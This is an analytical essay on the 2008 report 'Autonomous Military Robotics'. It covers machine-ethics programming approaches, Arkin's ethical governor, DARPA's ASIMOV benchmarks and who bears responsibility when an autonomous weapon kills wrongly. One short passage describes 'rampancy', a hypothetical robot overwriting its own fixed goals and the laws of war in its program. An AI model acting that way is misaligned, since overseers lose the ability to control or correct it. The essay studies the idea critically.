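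These are good reasons to distrust a fixed list of responses, but the third also counts against functional morality. If engineers can't predict how a simple robot will react to something new, they will hardly do better with one that reasons about right and wrong. The alternative is to keep robots in places their designers understand. The report ends up recommending something close to this, a "virtuous partial character" for a robot that enters only situations it can handle.

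### Top-down programming

In a top-down approach, the programmer picks an ethical theory, works out what a computer would need to apply it, and designs the software accordingly. The robot then uses the theory to rank its options.

One kind of ethical theory consists of duties. The report's main example is Immanuel Kant's theory, which holds that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means. Such rules can conflict, and a robot that follows them rigidly may do something terrible in a case its programmer did not imagine. Applying them also takes a great deal of knowledge. A robot with a rule against letting people come to harm would need to know about surgery, or it might stop a surgeon who is bending over a wounded soldier with a knife.

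Lin and colleagues add an objection that they consider apparently conclusive. A military robot would have a "slave morality", choosing its means but never its goals, so on a Kantian view all the ethics would belong to its commander. The objection seems much weaker than they think. A robot can follow rules written by a Kantian moral agent without being one, just as a calculator can add without understanding arithmetic. The objection would also count against the report's own later proposal that robots obey the laws of war.

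Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. In his stories they lead to deadlocks and loopholes. A criminal could have one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, so that none of them knows it is harming anyone. The laws don't work for armed robots because the first forbids killing.

Utilitarianism, the other top-down theory, has a single rule: choose the action with the best total consequences. A program would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action and pick the highest total. The report objects that nobody can do this calculation. The programmer must decide how far ahead to look, whose welfare counts and how to measure it, and the robot may not finish in time. But the report admits that people manage with rough estimates,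 and a robot that only has to act more ethically than human soldiers could do the same.

A more serious problem is that utilitarianism can require injustice. The report's example is executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. Basic utilitarianism also ignores the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it, which the doctrine of double effect depends on. If bombing a village's families would frighten its fighters into surrender and save more lives than it took, a utilitarian robot would bomb them, although the laws of war forbid this regardless of how many lives it would save.

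### Bottom-up programming

A bottom-up programmer doesn't start from a theory. The robot tries things, and the programmer rewards conduct that seems morally good.

Lin and colleagues describe three ways to develop ethical behaviour in a robot. The simplest is tuning, in which engineers adjust a system until it scores well on some measure, much as they would improve a chess program. The second imitates evolution. The programmer creates many slightly different agents, keeps the best, combines and alters them to make a new generation, and repeats. If cooperation evolved in animals, perhaps it could evolve in software. But "survival of the most moral" requires a measure of fitness, and it is unclear how a computer would recognise the most moral agent. The third is education. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then teach it, and Lin and colleagues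 ask whether a robot could go through the stages that psychologists have described in children's moral development.

The report finds that bottom-up systems work best with one clear goal, but a soldier has several. If engineers reward a patrol robot only for avoiding civilian deaths, it may learn not to patrol. If they also reward it for finding the enemy, they have to decide how to weigh the two goals, which again requires them to write down a moral theory. A trained robot also has no rules to fall back on when it meets a situation unlike its training, and a neural network provides no explanation of why it acted.

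The report also expected learning methods to stay "quite rudimentary" for the immediate future, which was a fair assessment in 2008 but is now out of date.

### A robot with a soldier's virtues

Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid of programmed principles and learning, because people seem to be hybrids too. We inherit some tendencies, learn from parents and friends, and reason from principles. One existing proposal was to make machines basically altruistic and let them learn how to act altruistically. Lin and colleagues reject this for military robots, because the military needs robots that will kill legitimate targets.

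"Autonomous Military Robotics" proposes virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from Aristotle and asks what kind of character a person has instead of which rule applies. Virtues depend partly on one's role, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. Lacking a conscience might look like a virtue in a hitman, but a true virtue must also help human life go well. On this view, a military robot should be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable at telling them apart.

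Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues through practice, and some philosophers had compared this with the way a neural network learns general responses from many examples. The bottom-up part of the robot would therefore be a trained network. The top-down part would be an explicit description of the virtues, which could be used to check the network's choices and to provide the explanations that the network can't.

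Virtues such as courage and mercy are hard to represent in software, and a programmer would also have to decide which should win when they conflict. If separate software explains a neural network's choice, the explanation may have little to do with what caused it. The report's moral case for military robots relies on their having no fear or rage, but people's virtues have an emotional basis, and the report admits that a virtuous machine might need emotions or something that works like them. A designer could try to include compassion and leave out anger, but that is much more delicate than building a machine with no emotions.

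The philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a different objection in 2012. He argued against Wallach and Allen's book, the source of the report's chapter, that building virtuous machines would itself violate virtue ethics. He had earlier made a similar argument about Kantian machines. The objection is a problem for the report because a good person would presumably not create a brave, loyal and just being only to send it to kill on command. A defender of the report could reply that the robot would merely behave as if it had these qualities, so building it would wrong nobody. But then the robot would not be virtuous in Aristotle's sense, and calling it virtuous would overstate what it is.

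Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, attribute the virtue to the person who uses the machine. They argue that a good soldier's sense of what a situation calls for can't be written down as rules, since programmers would probably have built it into the machine already if it could. This is a good argument against top-down programming but a less convincing one against learning, because a network trained on examples doesn't need written rules either. Their point about opacity is better. If a system flags an unarmed man as a threat for reasons nobody can discover, a human who checks the video can still stop the mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon with the same software may already have fired.

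### The law as a stand-in for morality

The report concedes that none of the ethical theories it considers was ready for use in a robot. For now, it proposes that engineers program in the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a proxy for a full morality, and make sure that the robot "steadfastly" obeys them.

Lin and colleagues see two advantages in this choice. Engineers would not need to settle disputes about general moral principles, and they could avoid the difficult relationship between what is moral and what is legal. The choice has some public support. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports further results from the online survey on military robots. The more specific a standard was, the more likely respondents were to think that it applied to soldiers and robots. The laws of war ranked highest and additional moral standards lowest.

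The report describes obedience to these rules as the robot's "virtuous character". This is hard to accept, because a few pages earlier it presents virtue ethics as the alternative to any approach in which morality means following the right rules, and repeats the view that only a virtuous person can apply moral rules properly. A robot that checks its actions against a list of rules is programmed top-down. Respect for the law is one of a soldier's virtues, which could be offered in the report's defence, but soldiers also need judgement for cases in which the law permits something they still ought not to do, such as a lawful strike on an enemy who is plainly about to surrender anyway.

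The report is also inconsistent about how clear the laws of war and rules of engagement are. The chapter on programming recommends them because they "make clear" what is legal, but according to the later list of 24 issues, they "leave much room for contradictory or vague imperatives". The second description is more accurate for the rules that matter most. The duty to limit harm to civilians is not clear enough to program, although a ban on torture is.

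### A rule that needs a number

The report's example is a rule of engagement to minimise collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. Taken literally, the rule would forbid every attack that endangers civilians, because not attacking minimises the damage. Commanders obviously mean something else, so Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot should hold fire if it expects to kill more civilians than combatants, or more than half as many civilians as combatants. They also ask whether it may kill five civilians to reach one senior commander, or do $10 million of unnecessary damage.

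The table applies three of these limits to invented attacks.

| Expected deaths | At most one civilian per combatant | At most one civilian per two combatants | One per combatant, but five for a senior commander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 fighters, 4 civilians | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4 fighters, 3 civilians | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 1 senior commander, 5 civilians | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

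A programmer can write any of these rules in a line of code, but cannot tell which one is right from the rule of engagement, because it contains no number.

Besides choosing a number, the programmer needs a rule for what counts as one attack. Suppose a house holds one fighter and three civilians, and a barracks next door holds six fighters and no civilians. Under either of the first two limits, the robot may not attack the house. But if it counts strikes on both buildings as one attack, the expected deaths are seven fighters and three civilians, and both limits allow it, even though nothing about the people in the house has changed.

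Probability causes a similar problem. A strike that is certain to kill three civilians has the same expected number of civilian deaths as one with a one in ten chance of killing thirty. Some commanders would treat the two strikes alike, while others would never risk killing thirty.

Counting combatants is also a poor measure of what the army gains, since a cook in uniform counts as much as a member of a missile crew. The exception for a senior commander is meant to fix this, but it would need an ever longer list of ranks and jobs. Soldiers don't have exact numbers either. But they can ask a superior or refuse to treat the house and barracks as one target, whereas the robot will apply whatever definition it has.

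### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech went ahead and filled in numbers. In 2009 they demonstrated an "ethical governor", usually counted as the first working software for ethical reasoning in a machine. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, and works as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack and passes it to the governor.
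2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into true or false statements, for instance that the target is near a hospital. It rejects any target whose identification falls below a level of certainty that people set before the mission.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
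4. It looks for an obligation, such as an order that enemy convoys must be engaged. If there is none, it also blocks the attack.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries weaker ones if the harm is too great for the importance of the target. If nothing passes, it blocks the attack.

The fourth step makes the governor more restrictive than the law. The robot does not attack even a legal target unless someone has ordered attacks of that kind. To prevent casual changes to the legal rules, the designers required a special two-key permission to alter them. Mission rules are stored in a separate memory and are easier to change.

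In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. That is probably the right result, but the reason is odd, because this rule would not have protected the same soldiers if they had been mourning in an open field.

In another simulation, the drone finds a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor picks a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spares both buildings, although people in the taxi may die. It accepts that risk because of a table that sets how much collateral damage is allowed for a target's military importance: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Someone had entered the convoy as level 2 before the mission. At level 1, the governor would have had to reject that release point because of the danger to people in the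 taxi.

Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical. The governor shows that software can apply a limit once it has one, but whoever fills in the table must still answer the report's hard question of how many deaths are acceptable for which target. The governor also assumes accurate discrimination, which was the other hard problem.

The governor is top-down, but it is only one of four components in Arkin's design. Another builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviours from the start, and a third advises operators about their responsibility. The fourth uses functions modelled on emotion to change the robot's behaviour after it acts unethically, which adds a little bottom-up learning. Arkin's 2007 design predates the report, and Lin and colleagues rely on it.

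### The Navy's project on moral competence

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research, which had funded the report, gave $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale for further work on the subject. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts, led the project. One of its examples was a robot that is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital when it comes across a second casualty and has to decide whether to stop.

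The researchers began with human psychology, asking which norms people follow, how they assign blame, and what a robot would need to take part in these practices. In one experiment, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a runaway train that would kill several workers unless someone diverted it towards one. People expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one worker, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

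If that result holds for war, engineers can't simply copy the rules for soldiers into robots, because the public will judge the same act differently when a robot does it. The report had already suggested that a robot's code might need to differ from a soldier's, but because robots need not value their own survival. The project and the report share a funder and a subject, but that doesn't show that one drew on the other.

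### Measuring ethics instead of programming it

The report says that any moral robot, however its makers program it, will need testing against standards from outside the system. DARPA took up this testing problem in its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). By December 2024 it had awarded seven contracts, to recipients including Lockheed Martin, RTX, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). Another recipient, CoVar, received a contract worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024).

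DARPA's ASIMOV programme is meant to quantify how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a particular machine is to handle it. It does not involve building weapons or writing control software. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page says that following the commander's intent is a key part of the standard, which makes it a professional code, like the report's, rather than a general morality. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA's announcement credits Isaac Asimov as the inspiration and mentions neither the report nor *Moral Machines*, so ASIMOV seems to have developed independently of them.

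The most detailed result so far is a benchmark from a team that includes Kitware and Duality Robotics. It is very probably a product of ASIMOV, because Duality AI (2025) announced it was working with Kitware on the programme. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from five principles: a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours and finally 135 things that a computer can measure in a simulation. The demonstration used a small drone that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them.

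Each measurement gets an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. For recognising a vehicle, the sample table derives this score from the hour of the day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. The score therefore measures how hard it is to see a truck, not how hard it is to know whether one may destroy it. Recognition does matter morally, since a drone that mistakes a bus for a truck may kill everyone on board, and the benchmark can also vary the number of bystanders. But the sample table has no cases like the funeral or the taxi.

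Strangely, a machine can raise its score by failing a test. Its score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests passed. In the worked example, the difficulties are 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three tests scores 30 with full confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest test, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence drops to about two thirds. Diller and colleagues want to keep success and failure separate, which is reasonable, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the drone that failed.

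In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales study how to combine ethical measurements into one decision. They simulate many situations and use the results to weight each factor, such as casualties or risk to troops. They acknowledge that proportionality is hard to quantify, but assume that someone has found an acceptable way to do it, so their work doesn't answer the report's question about the five civilians.

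The basic idea is to give a factor more weight the more it varies between scenarios, so casualties get less weight if they are high in every scenario. This makes some sense for choosing between given plans, because a factor that is the same for all of them cannot favour any one. But it is dangerous if nobody has included the plan of not attacking.

One of Akay and colleagues' formulas also seems to work backwards. They write that a factor should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. For each factor they calculate *p*, the share of its total variance that belongs to each course of action, and then the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. But their first method gives a higher weight to a factor with higher entropy. With two courses of action, a factor with equal shares has an entropy of 1, and a factor with shares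 of 95% and 5% has an entropy of about 0.29. The first factor therefore gets 78% of the weight and the second gets 22%, although the first should get less. Another of their methods, which compares the shares with the commander's prior beliefs, can avoid this. Still, the example shows how easily an error in a formula could lead a robot to kill the wrong person.

### Rules and learning in language models

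Researchers still divide programming approaches into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, but now apply them to systems that learn far better than anything in 2008. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements, as a bottom-up example. Its training is roughly the moral education that the report described as impossible for the time being. A modern model would also have little trouble with the surgeon and his knife, since its training data contains many descriptions of surgery. But people's everyday judgements contain little about how many civilians a convoy is worth, so learning from them does not provide the missing number.

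Researchers disagree about which approach suits these systems. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, chooses the top-down approach because explicit principles are easier to inspect and control, while training data may be biased. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis, combines explicit norms with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. It gives reasons similar to the report's, that rules are transparent and learning adapts to new surroundings. The thesis supports the report's preference for hybrids, but it adds norms to a learning agent, whereas the report wanted a robot with a soldier's character.

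A practical drawback of hybrids is that somebody usually has to write the rules or examples by hand. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes software in which a language model helps a person turn a broad principle into specific rules for a planning problem. The software could help a military lawyer list the cases that a rule of engagement leaves unclear, but the lawyer would still have to decide them.

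These works credit sources other than the report for their terms. *Principles2Plan* cites a 2005 article by Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach for the hybrid approach, published three years before the report and *Moral Machines*. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* takes the three categories from the paper on Delphi. The vocabulary is evidence of Allen and Wallach's influence, and the report was one of the early works to borrow it.

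*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) goes further in automating the rules. Its test questions are also called ASIMOV but are unrelated to DARPA's programme. A language model writes a rule for a robot, invents a situation where the rule gives a doubtful answer, and amends the rule to cover more cases. This is a sensible way to find gaps before a robot encounters them. For a weapon, though, an automatic amendment could turn a ban into a permission, so Arkin's two-key lock on the laws of war would be worth keeping.

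## Who is responsible when an autonomous robot kills wrongly

However engineers program an armed robot, it will sometimes kill the wrong person. In their conclusions, Lin and colleagues expect accidents to continue because robots cannot yet tell valid targets from invalid ones well enough. A court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner. But Rob Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon does the killing, there is nobody a court could fairly try, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

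### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors worked and its orders were clear. It attacked for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried when a machine does it.

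The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not be if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits. If the weapon also learned from experience, they could not have predicted or controlled what it did. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better person to hold responsible, because an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that the same holds for a robot that is merely unpredictable, but he thinks that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

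The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Punishing it makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of a soldier.

Sparrow's other premise is that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies this as a minimum of respect, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. If no one can answer for what a weapon does, using it is wrong. He did not think this ruled out the weapons of 2007, which he still considered similar to other long-range weapons.

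Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but the child understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expected robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it would risk punishing officers for things they could not control.

### The report's answer

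Lin and colleagues discuss Sparrow in their chapter on risk, under the heading of consent, although his argument is about blame. They first compare the robot to a child whose parents raise him to be a soldier, which most people think is permissible. They then admit that the child will grow up with free will and the robot will not. Their main answer makes use of that difference:

1. A military robot has a "slave morality". It may choose how to carry out its orders, but its goals always come from someone else.
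2. Anyone who is not free to disobey cannot be blamed for obeying. A soldier can refuse to shoot prisoners, even if he will suffer for it, so his orders do not excuse him. A properly programmed robot can disobey only by mistake.
3. The robot is therefore a tool, and ethics and military law both hold people responsible for the tools they choose.
4. The commanding officer chose to deploy the robot, so he is to blame for its crimes.
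5. There is an exception if someone deliberately misprogrammed the robot or a factory built it badly, and the officer did not know. The programmer or manufacturer is then responsible.

"Autonomous Military Robotics" argues that machine learning does not change who is responsible. A robot can learn better ways to reach its goals, but the laws of war and the rules of engagement would sit in a part of the program that learning cannot alter. The report uses the term "rampancy" for a robot overwriting its own basic goals, and says this must be avoided "at all costs". Such a robot might become responsible instead of the officer, which the report considers another reason not to build it.

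Much of this proves that the robot is not to blame, which Sparrow already accepted. Lin and colleagues give very little space to the important step, the one about tools. Sparrow objected that a weapon that picks its own targets is not an ordinary tool, and the difference between goals and means does not answer that objection. If the goal is to stop the enemy crossing a river, deciding which people on the bank to shoot is a choice of means.

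The answer does improve on Sparrow's example. A robot with the laws of war fixed in its program would bomb prisoners only by mistake, for instance because it failed to recognise a white flag, and not to avoid having to guard them. Such a mistake is closer to a stray shell hitting them than to a war crime.

Keeping the rules fixed constrains the robot less than Lin and colleagues suppose. A rule against attacking people who surrender has no effect unless the robot recognises a surrender, and recognition is the part that engineers are most likely to leave to learning. Suppose that after several ambushes the robot learns that people who walk towards it with raised arms are often attackers. It will then break the rule, even though nobody has changed it. Lin and colleagues seem unsure how tightly the rules bind the robot. They write that it can disobey only by mistake, and then that the officer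 answers for any crimes it "chooses to commit".

### What the officer could have foreseen

In that example, nobody deliberately misprogrammed the robot, and the factory built it as designed. The exception therefore does not apply, and the officer takes the blame by default. Whether this is fair depends on what he could have known.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) uses Sparrow's case to defend blaming the officer. He had control because he could have left the weapon switched off, and he could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make errors. This is close to the report's answer, although the paper starts from the claim that an AI system is not an agent at all.

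But by this argument, almost everyone would be guilty. Any officer who sends out a patrol can foresee that somebody may shoot the wrong person, and nobody thinks he is to blame for every such mistake. His blame depends on whether the risk he took was reasonable.

Suppose that in tests a robot wrongly fired on one in every 10,000 people it met. An officer who uses it to guard a remote fuel depot, where it meets a few people a month, takes a small risk and deserves little blame if it kills a trespasser. If he sends it to a market that 5,000 people visit each day, he should expect it to shoot someone wrongly about every two days, and he is plainly to blame. But if the robot has kept learning since the tests and is now ten times worse, an officer who relies on the old figure is at fault only if he had reason to doubt it.

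Wood and Rebera suggest negligence, which is a better basis for blame than the choice of a tool. They note that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. On this view, the officer is responsible for taking an unreasonable risk, not for the killing as if he had fired the shot himself.

This leaves some killings for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow allows for that, since accidents happen in every war. He objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. An army could keep such cases rare by stopping the robot from learning after testing and by giving officers accurate error rates.

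Sparrow's principle also seems too strict. If a platoon would wrongly kill ten villagers and a robot would kill two, the principle favours the platoon, because a court could try its members. Soldiers would probably commit more crimes without prosecutions, but the threat of punishment can't deter a robot, so it has to deter the people who build, buy and deploy robots.

### Does the report contradict itself?

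Lin and colleagues write that slave morality "solves Sparrow's dilemma". A few pages later, they list "unclear responsibility" as the first of their 24 issues and say that holding the commanding officer responsible "may oversimplify matters". If inadequate testing let a design fault through, they write, the procurement officer or the manufacturer might be responsible instead.

These passages can be reconciled if the report means that somebody is always responsible, even if it takes an inquiry to find out who. That is a reasonable reply to Sparrow, who claimed that there may be nobody to hold responsible. But then Lin and colleagues have not solved the problem of responsibility, although they say they have. They also write that an army could "simply stipulate" who is responsible, but Sparrow had already considered this solution and called it unfair to the officer.

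Another conflict is harder to resolve. In the chapter on programming, Lin and colleagues reject duty-based ethics partly because, on a Kantian view, a slave morality would leave all the ethics to the robot's commander. In the chapter on risk, they rely on the same conclusion to blame the commander, and they even use Kant's idea of autonomy to show that the robot is not responsible.

The report can't keep both passages, and it should drop the earlier one. We can use a theory to decide whom to blame even if it would make a poor set of instructions for a machine, so Lin and colleagues may use Kant for blame and something else for programming. But then slave morality is not a reason to reject duty-based programming. Their preferred approach also has an odd consequence. They say that a robot with a slave morality is not responsible under virtue ethics either, so the robot they want to give a soldier's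 virtues would deserve neither praise nor blame for having them.

### Negligence, children and corporations

The chapter on law, to which the consultant Peter Asaro contributed, begins by treating robots as ordinary products. If small children choke on the plastic missiles of a toy robot, their parents can sue the maker for compensation under civil law. If someone builds a robot with a bomb inside and it kills people in the street, the state prosecutes the builder under criminal law.

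A maker can be negligent in two ways. It can fail to warn customers of a danger it knows about, or fail to take proper care by missing a danger it should have foreseen. Lin and colleagues call proper care "perhaps the central issue in practical robot ethics", because nobody, whether maker or officer, can easily foresee what a learning robot will do.

A company accused of negligence may argue that it followed its industry's usual practice. This industry-standard defence leaves the public poorly protected when the industry is new, because a few careless firms can set the standard by which a court judges them all. Lin and colleagues want robot makers to agree on proper standards.

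Lin and colleagues expect courts to treat some robots as quasi-agents long before anyone considers them persons. They compare this status to that of children, whose lives the law protects as it does adults' but who cannot sign contracts. They also mention the law of agency, under which an athlete is bound by a contract that his agent signs for him. Similarly, they suggest, people who let a robot act for them could be legally responsible for what it does. They would consider a statute to make this explicit, as long as it neither ruined owners nor freed bad designers from liability.

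Sparrow and the report both compare robots with children but draw opposite conclusions. The law has managed to deal with children for centuries, which supports the report's conclusion. But the rules about guardians and agents mostly settle who may sign contracts and who must pay damages. They do not make a father guilty of murder because his son killed someone, so they give little support to the claim that an officer is to blame for his robot's crimes.

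Punishing the robot would achieve none of the usual aims. The robot owes society no debt, changing its program would repair it rather than morally reform it, and punishing it would not deter other robots. An army might destroy it, but only to prevent further harm, as one destroys a dangerous dog. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

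Lin and colleagues compare punishing robots to punishing corporations, which the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow said have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Courts still punish corporations, mainly with fines, which work because corporations exist to make money. A robot has a body, but it doesn't exist to make money, so a fine would not work on it. The comparison is more useful for the company that sold the robot, because a large fine gives its managers a reason to test the next one better.

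### One accident with three causes

A hypothetical accident shows how far this law can go. An army robot guarding a road outside a town shoots a plumber one night because it mistakes his pipe for a rifle. Investigators find three faults. The camera came from a bad batch and gives a grainy picture in the dark. The recognition algorithm allows the robot to fire even when the picture is too poor to identify anything. An officer ordered the robot to work at night, although the manual warned against it.

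Suppose the investigators can also estimate how many people the robot would wrongly shoot out of every 10,000 it meets.

| | By day | At night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good camera | 1 | 5 |
| Bad camera | 2 | 40 |

The bad camera and the order to work at night together raise the number of wrongful shootings from 1 to 40. The camera maker can argue that the camera's fault adds only one, and that the officer's order adds the other 38. The officer can argue that night work with a good camera adds only four, and that the bad camera adds the other 35. Both calculations are correct. An algorithm that held fire when the picture was poor might have prevented nearly all 40 shootings.

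To divide responsibility, a court would therefore have to judge how far each party fell short of proper care, as well as what each one caused. Suppose it assigns 20% to the camera maker, 30% to the software company and 50% to the officer, and sets the damages at $1 million. If the manual had contained no warning, much of the officer's share would move to the company that wrote the manual. If every competitor's software also fired on the basis of poor pictures, the software company would try to defend itself by arguing that it met the industry standard.

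Lin and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility for robots in this way, which works well for financial compensation. They describe joint and several liability as holding all parties equally responsible for compensation. More precisely, it lets the victim collect the full amount from any one party, which matters if another cannot pay.

Criminal guilt, though, can't be divided into percentages. The officer was careless but did not mean to kill a civilian, and quite possibly nobody in the story committed a war crime.

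### Suing a military supplier in the United States

The plumber's family would have trouble collecting their $1 million from American defendants. The federal government is immune from claims that arise from combat in wartime, so if the court counts the robot's guard duty as combat, the family would probably lose the officer's half. Suppliers also have a strong defence, which was already twenty years old in 2008, but Lin and colleagues do not mention it in their chapter on law.

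The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) restates the test from that case. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes how the defence still succeeds, in this case against a claim over an Osprey aircraft that crashed after its engine took in sand.

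The camera maker is in the weakest position under this test because its camera did not conform to the specifications. If the camera was a standard commercial model, the defence would generally not apply anyway. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), a federal district court in California noted that *Boyle* covered design defects and had not directly settled whether the defence extends to manufacturing defects.

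The software company's liability depends on what the army specified. In the Supreme Court's example, if the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the maker, the maker must still include the safety features that state law requires. Software that learns from examples is similar, because the army can specify its accuracy but hardly ever what it should learn. The defence may therefore protect the company less well when the fault is learned than when it is a badly placed hatch.

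The closest real case is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air defence system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the relatives held the defendants responsible "to differing degrees", much as in the example of the plumber. The judges rejected all the claims, including those against the companies, because they thought the law imposed no duty of care towards people the military targets in combat.

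*Hencely* makes such broad protection harder to defend. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor on an American base in Afghanistan blew himself up there in 2016, killing five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had supervised him badly. A wounded soldier sued Fluor, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the wartime setting did not by itself block his claim. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that plaintiffs may now proceed by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted. Justice Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would blame the military, so a jury might have to judge wartime decisions. Any attempt to divide blame for the plumber's death would have the same effect.

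It is unclear how much of *Koohi* is still good law. A court can still dismiss a claim that in effect challenges a military decision, and a person aboard the *Vincennes* decided to fire. Nobody made that decision in the plumber's case, so the software company would have to argue that the robot's shot was the army's decision because the army deployed the robot. The report makes the same argument in reply to Sparrow, and in an American court it would mainly protect the supplier.

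### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers still disagree about whether the responsibility gap exists. Grey and Segerie describe the worry much as Sparrow did, that no human bears appropriate moral responsibility for the particular decision to kill. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Wood and Rebera hold that machines only execute processes and do not decide or choose anything, which supports the report's view of the robot as a tool. But even if they are right, the officer is no better informed, so their view cannot establish that he deserves the blame.

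Sparrow later put more weight on respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that using autonomous weapons is no more disrespectful than using weapons that armies already accept.

People disagree partly because "responsibility" means several things. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of humans working with swarms of robots, lists four gaps in responsibility. After the plumber's death, there may be nobody who deserves blame, the officer may be unable to explain why the robot fired, and the army may not give the public an explanation. The fourth gap arises before the accident, if nobody had the knowledge, power or motivation to prevent it. The 2008 report's reply to Sparrow deals only with blame. Naming the officer in advance might motivate him to be careful, but he still would not know that his camera came from a bad batch.

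It may also make him a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine who takes the blame for a failure that many others helped to cause. The opposite abuse is "agency laundering", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes as distancing oneself from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. The report's rule protects well against laundering, but for the same reason it encourages armies to scapegoat junior officers.

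*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) recounts a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that judge options by several criteria. If a group's procedure always leaves someone responsible for the outcome and never splits responsibility into fragments, then one person must be deciding everything. The proof does not strictly apply to weapons procurement, which is not the kind of vote they studied. Still, it suggests that naming the commander looks tidy on paper because it treats him as if he had made decisions that also belonged to engineers, buyers and testers.

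In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This is fairer than the report's rule, because the person volunteers and is senior enough to insist on better testing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. If a general had done everything right and the robot still killed the plumber, it would be hard to justify sending the general to prison.

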